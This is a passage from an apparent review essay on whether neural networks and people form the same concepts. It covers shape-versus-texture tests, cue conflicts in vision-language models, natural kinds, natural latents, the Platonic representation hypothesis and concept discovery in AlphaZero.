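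The choice of pictures can raise a score as well. If half of them show animals on grass and half show cars on roads, people will rate the animals as similar to each other, and likewise the cars. A network that responds only to grass and roads will produce much the same ranking. Researchers have to include pictures that separate the object from its usual background, such as a car on grass, to find out which one the network uses.

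### Similarity that changes with context

The methods described so far assign each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, but Goodman and Tversky had argued that similarity changes with the situation. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this into the odd-one-out test. One of their examples shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart picture resembles the dog picture because both contain an animal, and it resembles the canoe picture because both contain a vehicle. Their model without context chose the dog as the odd one out. When the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe.

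The new model lets the context picture c determine how much each property counts:

similarity of i and j, given c = xᵢᵀ A꜀ xⱼ

A꜀ is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. In the simplest case it has one weight per property. Suppose the properties are "contains an animal" and "is a vehicle". Then the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (1, 1). With equal weights, the cart is as similar to the dog as to the canoe, so the test has no answer. If the network doubles the weight of "contains an animal" when the context picture is the deer, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2 while its similarity to the canoe stays at 1, so the canoe is the odd one out.

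Adding context always improved predictions of people's choices, by up to 15 per cent, across three types of vision model, with and without the tuning by Muttenthaler's team. Some of the apparent difference between people and networks may therefore come from comparing judgments made in a context with similarities calculated without one.

The people in this study saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each answer into sets of three by combining the two chosen pictures with one that the person had passed over, which they counted as the odd one out. But someone who picked two pictures because each resembled the central one may not have thought that they resembled each other. Even where the new model's choices match people's, it probably reaches them differently. It can reweight any direction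 in its space of activity, while people, according to research the paper cites, shift their attention among a limited set of established dimensions.

### Shape against texture

The best-known comparison of people and networks sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The study's nine experiments had 97 participants in total.

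The researchers discarded answers that matched neither cue and calculated

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape share was 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a shape share of 22.1 per cent, and three other networks scored between 17 and 43 per cent. The training images accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer helped to predict the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on those pictures had a shape share of 81 per cent. It also classified images more accurately under most kinds of distortion. Many researchers concluded that people recognize objects by shape and ordinary convolutional networks by texture.

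Later work has found several ways in which the test itself could have produced much of the gap:

- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that whitened the background and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in step with the amount of texture in the picture.
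- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise this objection, and add that the "texture" often contains pieces of outline from the object it came from.
- The formula hides how often a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape share as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. When they let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. In roughly three-quarters of cases, the networks recognized neither.

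People had trouble with the textures too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures in the two sets of pictures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

### Removing one cue at a time

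Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test of what happens when a cue disappears. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy the overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to destroy local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges, and to remove colour they turned the picture grey. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories, and people chose from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of its accuracy on the original pictures each kept, in per cent:

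| What the researchers disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Losing local shape reduced accuracy most for both people and networks, and the older style of network lost far more than people did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people on overall shape, local shape and texture. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, came slightly closer than CLIP on colour, keeping 98.7 per cent of its accuracy when colour was removed.

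The comparison between rows is less reliable than it looks, because the treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removes more. Comparing people with networks within a row avoids this problem and gives a result closer to the old one. With smoothing, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent, so that network relied on texture more than people did, or at least was more affected by smoothing. But it also lost more than people from every other change, including the loss of colour, which suggests that part of the gap is a general weakness with altered pictures. The shuffled grids also create artificial edges, and some of the networks had been trained on pictures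 with missing patches.

CLIP's results do not show that it recognizes things the way people do, because two observers can each keep 76 per cent of their accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier research in which even robust networks made different mistakes from people.

The cues a network relies on also vary with its task. The same architecture relied more on texture when the team trained it on aerial and satellite pictures, and more on colour when they trained it on medical pictures. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, and a stain's colour can matter in a tissue sample. A preference for shape that helps a network recognise cats and cars might make it less accurate on these images.

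Kim and colleagues instead built pictures that each contain only one cue, such as the outline of an hourglass or the surface of a strawberry. People agreed much better on these (0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures). By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 instead of 0.77, while two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. However, this test shows which cues a network can use on their own, and these may not be the ones it uses when both are present. Kim and colleagues also checked their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so its agreement with those expectations is not independent evidence.

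### Conflicting cues in vision-language models

Many current models take pictures and text together, and language seems to affect which cues they use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers moved them from texture towards shape. The widest recent comparison, by Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, goes beyond shape and texture to seven other conflicts. In one, a word written across a picture names a different object. In another, the blurry outlines come from one object and the fine detail from another. They collected ten human answers per picture from a total of 54,122 people, who reported 140 countries. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the first cue named in each row, for people and three of the models:

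| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or written word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |
| Blurry outlines or fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Left or right picture | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Foreground or background picture | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |

The models differ from each other as much as they differ from people, and even models of different sizes from the same family can have opposite preferences. On written words, people fall between the models. It therefore makes little sense to contrast a single machine way of seeing with the human one.

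People's preference for blurry outlines may depend on viewing conditions. Gavrikov and colleagues note that a preference like the one they found usually indicates that the picture was small or far away, which makes fine detail disappear. A participant who moved closer to the screen might answer more like Gemma.

Instructions also change the results. When told to go by the written word, the models in the table did so more than 98 per cent of the time. When told to go by the outlines or the detail, they did so in only 48 to 68 per cent of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues trained probes on the models' activity and found that several of the cues the models often failed to use when instructed were hard to read from it. A model that follows the instruction can use either cue and has a default, but one that often fails to follow it may lack a usable representation of the cue. Its answers to the neutral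 question wouldn't reveal this. People also struggle to override their defaults. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) cites an experiment in which people told to identify the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape share of 70 per cent.

People and models can also give the same answer on a conflict test for different reasons. In the Stroop test, a colour word appears in ink of another colour, for example "red" in green ink, and people find it hard to ignore the word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that eight vision-language models also favoured the word over the ink. The paper traces this to the models' representations, in which the word and the colour carry unequal weight. CLIP favoured the colour instead when the picture looked more like an icon than a sign. Psychologists usually explain the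 human effect by years of practice, which make reading automatic. The two explanations may be related, but the shared preference for the word does not establish that.

### Metamers

Researchers use conflict tests to find cases where people and networks respond to different properties, and metamers to find differences that a system ignores altogether. The term "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. For a network, metamers are two different inputs that produce the same activity in a chosen layer.

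The two rows of pixels that gave the same output after pooling, one with a single bar and one with two, are metamers in this sense, although a person can immediately tell them apart. To make metamers for a real network, researchers can start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the activity in some layer matches the activity produced by a photograph, such as one of a dog. They then ask people what the new picture shows. If people see only noise, that layer doesn't distinguish between two pictures that look different to people.

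Any system that abstracts must treat some different inputs alike, so having metamers is not a defect. An instrument that measures wavelengths would distinguish the lights that look identical to people. The comparison tests whether a network and a person ignore the same differences. It has an advantage over comparing answers to ordinary photographs, where a network and a person can agree while using different properties, because those properties usually occur together. Its weakness is that the adjusted pictures may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A network that treats a strange pattern as a dog might still ignore the same differences as people do among natural pictures. The result also depends on which layer is tested, because later layers have usually discarded more information.

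In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues extended the idea from pictures to tasks. Players saw a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing. They had to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In each version of the game, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern.

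To build a matching task without the rule, the researchers trained a network on the rule's boards to guess a hidden tile from all the others. They then took a random board, covered each tile in turn and recoloured it according to the network's guess, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards closely matched the originals in simple statistics, such as the number of red tiles.

People did better on the boards made from rules than on the matched ones. Neural networks trained on many boards of each kind did slightly better on the matched ones. People also beat the networks on the rule boards and lost to them on the matched boards, so neither type of player is simply better at the game. Kumar and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that people use the rules, while these networks learn statistical patterns that go with them.

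There are other possible explanations. People had not trained on the boards, but they had seen rectangles and symmetrical shapes all their lives, and may find them easier because they are familiar. A neural network generated the matched boards, so by design they contain the sort of regularities that neural networks pick up, and the control task may favour the artificial players. The study also tested particular kinds of network on a narrow task, so it does not show what larger systems can learn.

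### Learning new categories

Studies of category learning give people and networks the same unfamiliar categories and compare how each generalizes. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), Qiu and Leong taught 24 children aged five to seven about invented objects with names such as "modi". An object's shape, size or surface pattern determined whether it was a modi. Children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each, and the experimenter named the modis in one, three or all six pairs. The children then had to pick out the modis among 12 new objects. Qiu and Leong also trained a convolutional network on the same pairs, repeating the training from 20 random starts.

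The study also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In an easy pair, a modi and a non-modi might differ only in size. In a hard pair they also differed in other ways, such as colour. Averaging the published results over these conditions and over the amounts of naming gives the following percentages:

| What defines the category | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70.5 | 95.2 |
| Shape | 92.5 | 62.5 |
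| Pattern | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| All three together | 83.8 | 80.8 |

The children and the network found different things hard, although the last row alone would suggest that they learn these categories about equally well. With easy pairs and only one of them named, every child learned the shape-based categories perfectly, while the network scored 53 per cent, close to chance. With hard pairs, the network learned the size-based categories perfectly, while the children's scores ranged from 48 to 62 per cent. More naming generally helped the network but made no reliable difference to the children. Qiu and Leong therefore argue that comparisons should cover the whole pattern of successes and failures, because similar averages can hide different patterns.

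Some of the contrast may come from differences in the procedure. When the experimenter did not name the objects in a pair, children heard only "Look at these!", but the network still received a signal for whether the two belonged to the same category. The scoring also seems to have differed. The paper describes the children's score as the number of modis they found out of six, which would give full marks to a child who pointed at everything, while the network's score also took into account objects that were not modis. Unlike the network, the children had years of practice with everyday words, many of which pick out things by shape. Qiu and Leong cite research in which simple networks developed a preference for shape after seeing only a few examples, so the network's difficulty with shape may not be permanent.

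Children's results also differ from adults', so researchers must choose which people to compare networks with. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, tested more than 200 trained networks alongside macaques, U.S. children and adults, and Tsimane people from the Bolivian Amazon. All did match-to-sample tasks, which involve choosing which of two items goes with a sample. The tasks covered resemblance in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items.

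Relations are the most abstract of these. If the sample is two identical circles, for example, the correct match is two identical squares, not a circle with a triangle, even though that pair also contains a circle. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that fewer species pass tests of relations than tests of matching single shapes, and that children pass the relational tests later.

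As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of adults, and so did the monkeys'. Yet representational similarity analysis showed structure that the networks shared with every human group. These results are compatible because a network can share part of people's ranking and still choose a different odd one out, as network A did in the earlier example. How closely a network matched people depended on its architecture, size and training, and on whether it had learned from language.

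Li and colleagues suggest that networks that fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. To place a network and a monkey at the same stage, one would need to show that they give the same answers to the same questions, not just that they match adults equally often. Suppose that each gives the adult answer on six out of ten two-choice questions. They agree with each other on all ten if they depart from adults on the same four questions, but on only two if they depart on different questions with no overlap.

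## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

A network can group things as people do either because people influenced its training or because the network and people learned about the same world. If some groupings fit the world better than others, a machine's categories could match ours even where we had little influence on them.

### Natural kinds

Philosophers call a grouping that reflects the structure of the world a natural kind. Gold is a standard example. All samples have the same atomic number, which helps explain why they also share a colour, a melting point and a resistance to rust. Things that weigh less than a kilogram are not a natural kind, because they have almost nothing else in common.

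W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection explains why it works as well as it does. Creatures that grouped foods and predators in useless ways tended to die before they had offspring. But selection only favours groupings that help a species survive, so a quality such as colour can be prominent in human perception and unimportant in physics. Quine thought that a mature science replaces the inborn sense of similarity with more exact standards, such as chemical composition, and eventually no longer needs a general notion of similarity.

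David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Any set of things corresponds to some property, but on his view only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, and things that share those are objectively alike. Physics aims to discover these properties. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones, so "green" is more natural than "grue". This would block the ugly duckling theorem, because most of the properties it counts would have little or no weight. Lewis's view helps less with the fox, the starfish and the cat, because definitions of "mammal" and "orange" in terms of fundamental physics would both be enormously long, and nobody knows which is shorter.

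Richard Boyd's account fits biology better. He defines a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. Common descent gives mammals fur, milk, warm blood and a four-chambered heart. A member of a kind can lack any one of its properties, so a hairless cat is still a mammal. Someone who learns that a fox has a four-chambered heart can reasonably expect a cat to have one too, but has no reason to expect one in an orange starfish just because it shares the fox's colour. This is a good reason to give kinship more weight than colour, regardless of what most people answer.

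John Dupré accepts that kinds are real but denies that there is one correct set of them. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family, a grouping that was reasonable for botany but useless for cooking. Dupré would say that the cook's categories also follow real differences between plants. On this view, the facts rule out many classifications but leave several good ones, and the choice among those depends on a person's purposes.

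Boyd's account suggests that learners will converge on the same categories if they have to predict many properties of the same things, while Dupré's suggests that they will do so only as far as their purposes overlap.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, restates the idea of favoured groupings as a claim about information. A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but their individual movements have almost no predictable effect on anything across the room. A few summary quantities, such as temperature, capture nearly all the information that matters at a distance. The hypothesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that most physical systems have such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of other learners will come to use approximately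 the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of this claim a mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but includes in its model to explain what it does observe. Suppose a system has two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
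- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can work it out from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

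Coin flips illustrate the conditions. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and we flip it in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second. But if we already knew that the chance of heads was 0.9, the first batch would not change what we expect from the second. The chance of heads therefore meets the mediation condition. It also comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, since either batch alone lets us estimate it to within about 0.03. Neither batch gives the exact value, so redundancy holds only for a suitably rounded one.

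Other summaries of the same flips fail one of the conditions:

| Latent | Makes the batches independent | Recoverable from either batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether heads or tails is more common | No | Almost always |
| Complete record of the first batch | Yes | No |

If we know only that heads is more common, the batches are still not independent, because we would expect more heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first than after seeing 600. Knowing the complete record of the first batch does make them independent, since there is nothing more to learn about that batch. But nobody could reconstruct that record from the second batch.

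### What the theorems prove

The main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines every latent that meets the redundancy condition, because information present in both parts must be contained in whatever accounts for the connection between them. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion also holds only approximately.

For the coin, Wentworth and Lorell calculate how uncertain we would be, on average, about which side was more common in the first batch if we had seen only the second. The answer is 0.058 bits. It is small because the batches are likely to disagree only when the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6 per cent of the possible values. The theorem then guarantees that if we know the chance of heads, our remaining uncertainty about the more common side is at most twice that amount, or about 0.12 bits.

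A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, and any two natural latents for the same parts contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from Bob's latents. They also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must be natural if it is guaranteed to be worked out from whatever latents Bob uses. Bob might use the complete record of either part as a latent, so Alice's latent has to be one that can be worked out from each part alone.

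If Alice is a person and Bob a machine, this is a way for human and machine concepts to correspond without the machine copying people. But the guarantee holds only if the learners make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the system into those parts in the same way. Bob's latents must also account for the whole connection between the parts, and a natural latent has to exist, which is often not the case. For example, a father's height helps to predict his son's, but no informative quantity can be determined exactly from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone.

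In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems in earlier versions of the theory concerned infinitely large systems, that the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables, and that hardly anyone had run experiments. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems cover finite systems and approximate cases, which largely answers the first objection, but the objection about variables still applies. Wentworth replied that causes act locally, so the world comes with a preferred division into neighbouring regions. The critics doubted that this was enough, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the centre of mass depends on all the particles at once. The difficulty resembles the choice of columns in formal concept analysis, where the columns in the table determine which categories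 the method can find.

Chan and colleagues also pointed out that the theory did not explain how a learner encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. If Bob stores the complete record of the first batch, he can work out the approximate chance of heads by counting, but he may never do so. The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information, but not that he uses it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, plausibly but without proof, that learners with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents because these latents are compact.

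*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers a rival theory in which concepts can change. Astronomers, for example, named the morning star and the evening star separately before recognizing both as Venus, and they later stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Hu treats concepts as parts of a learner's experience, where each part must be recoverable from the rest. A part that simply copied everything else would also meet this requirement, so Hu prefers divisions that add little repetition and assigns each new observation to the concept that can describe it most briefly. On this account, two learners might draw different boundaries along the way but eventually agree. Natural latents lack this flexibility because Wentworth and Lorell's theorems assume that the learners' predictions already agree.

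### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known empirical argument for convergence. They propose that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are the shadows in this comparison, and networks trained on either would gradually recover the reality behind them.

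Their measure compares neighbours. For each picture, one lists the k pictures that a network represents as most similar, makes the same list for another network, and calculates

overlap = (number of pictures on both lists) / k

The average over all pictures is 1 if the lists always match. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could perform more tasks were more alike. They then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the two. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely.

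"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove a convergence result for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain contrastive learners in this world end up with representations whose similarities are, apart from a constant,

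similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If foxes appear in 1 per cent of scenes, snow in 10 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Descriptions match events one to one, so "fox" and "snow" occur together in the text exactly as often as foxes and snow do in the pictures, and both learners arrive at the same similarities.

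The real world does not meet this assumption. A description of a solar eclipse omits most of what a viewer sees, and a photograph cannot show that its owner believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues discuss both cases and expect convergence only up to the information that two sources share. The formula also measures which things occur together, not which are of the same kind. For example, foxes may occur with snow more often than with cats, even though foxes and cats are both animals.

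The measured agreement was also low. The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### How much of the convergence survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can raise its similarity scores. When representations contain many numbers and there are few test items, unrelated representations can look similar on some measures. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

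To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and noted the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.20 gives a calibrated score of 0.125. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models, then checked how closely each measure still correlated with the language models' ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that uses all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and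 say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarser than it sounds. The collection had only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours were the nearest 1 per cent. A picture of a car might have other cars as neighbours in both networks because the collection contained nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure had not stopped working. When they looked at the nearest 1 per cent instead, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

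In one of their illustrations of this, the vision model is given a car and finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Longer captions brought the two closer, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The original study's upward trend also did not continue with newer language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests, though it partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

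Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the standards of agreement by strength in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is close to the weakest kind. The results therefore support a shared division into broad categories such as cars and animals, but give little support to a single complete representation of reality. They also fit Dupré's view, since grouping cars by pose and grouping them by model both follow real differences.

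### Features that networks share with brains

Two networks can differ overall and still share some features. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined more than 200,000 dimensions of the activity of vision networks, where a dimension is a direction along which a network's responses to pictures vary. They scored each dimension by how well they could predict it from the activity of other networks and, separately, from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 pictures.

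Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little relation to the brain scans. A small number appeared in nearly all the networks, and these best matched the brain. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its measured similarity to the brain hardly changed. This held whether the networks differed in architecture or in training task.

Dimensions that networks shared did not always match the brain well. Untrained networks with random weights also shared dimensions, such as responses to broad changes in brightness, but these matched the brain scans much less well. Chen and Bonner add that if a set of networks were trained to count the red pixels in a picture, they would all share that feature, but it would tell us little about vision.

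Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied what the shared dimensions contain. They reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, using 22,248 pictures of everyday objects, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred across models. People then looked at the pictures that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions and said whether they shared a meaning or an appearance. They could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent grouped pictures at least partly by meaning, for example as animals or food.

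The shared dimensions were also modestly better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions gave the human answer 42 per cent of the time and the other half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques. But the convergence is far from complete. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. The model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to each model's similarities as the shared ones did, so they were not just noise.

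### The influence of shared data

All this evidence is weaker because the networks learned from photographs and captions that people made, often from overlapping parts of the internet. Two networks may both separate animals from vehicles because the world contains two such clusters, or because people photograph and describe animals and vehicles differently. Koepke and colleagues say that networks trained on overlapping internet data would be expected to agree on broad categories. Shuffling the captions does not remove this problem, since it only rules out agreement by chance.

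*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that aligned activity may reflect a spurious correlation instead of a shared reality. It argues that the Platonic hypothesis therefore needs a stronger account of what a representation is about. With the pictures of animals on grass, for example, two networks could get a high similarity score whether both represent the animals or both represent the grass.

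Researchers have partly tested the influence of training data by varying it. Mahner and colleagues compared seven models with the same architecture and training task but different collections of captioned web pictures. These models varied less in how widely their dimensions were shared than seven randomly chosen models would. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet made no detectable difference. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner found some shared dimensions even among networks trained separately on objects, faces, places and mixed scenes.

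These comparisons show that the networks don't need to be trained on the same pictures, but not that they can do without pictures selected by people, since people selected every collection. Very narrow data did seem to matter. In another of Mahner and colleagues' comparisons, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056 for shared dimensions, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

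People also chose the networks and the test. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that designers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Mahner and colleagues note that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects. Of the nine models they examined that researchers had tuned on human similarity judgments, eight had gained more widely shared dimensions. This could mean that human judgments contain information about the structure of the world, or that the other models already had a human slant and tuning brought these models closer to it.

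Human language alone is unlikely to explain the match between the macaques and the networks, because macaques don't learn human language. But macaques have visual systems much like ours, and the researchers showed them pictures that people had chosen, so the match could come from the structure of the world or from primate vision and people's choice of pictures. GraphCast's partial representation of cyclones is in some ways better evidence, because GraphCast learned it without storm labels, although people still selected the variables. A stronger test would train several networks on recordings that nobody had framed or selected for human interest, and look for categories that occur in all of them.

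### Convergence without a human concept

Even if machines agreed perfectly on a category, that would not show that people have a concept for it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) treat agreement among machines and the existence of a matching human concept as independent, so two separately trained language models could converge on a distinction that no human concept adequately describes. Likewise, if many vision networks learned to tell male from female retinas by the same visual pattern, their agreement would be evidence that the pattern exists in the photographs, but ophthalmologists might still be unable to see or describe it.

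The results on shared dimensions do not rule out the possibility that networks share distinctions that people lack. People could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, but those dimensions came from pictures of objects that people already have names for. Distinctions that people lack have little chance to show up in such pictures.

A natural latent need not have a human counterpart either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to learners that make the same predictions about the same observations. Nobody predicts the fine detail of one half of a retinal photograph from the other half. A network that does might find a natural latent there, and other networks might find the same one, even if no person has a concept from which it could be derived.

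## Machine concepts that people lack, and the difficulty of finding them

The best evidence that a network can learn useful concepts that people lack comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with the rules and random weights, and learned by playing against itself without seeing a human game. It then beat the best earlier chess programs, which already played better than any person. For each position, its network assigns a probability to every possible move and predicts the result of the game, and a separate search procedure uses these to look ahead.

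### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned many familiar concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested for more than a hundred, such as whether a player is in check or could capture the opponent's queen. They computed each concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained probes to read it from each layer of the network. The probes did poorly on the untrained network, but for many concepts their accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

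AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones. Most human concepts became readable in the first half of the network, and later layers made them no clearer. As AlphaZero improved, a standard chess program's measure of threats first became easier to read from the network's activity and then harder. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activity into components without using labels, but they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

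### New concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players did not already have. They assumed that AlphaZero often prefers one sequence of moves to another because some concept is more present in it. For a given position, they compared the sequence that the search preferred with sequences it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer, that satisfied

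v · (activity in the preferred sequence) ≥ v · (activity in the rejected sequence)

after every move. Among the lists that did, they chose the one whose entries were smallest in total, which sets most of them to zero.

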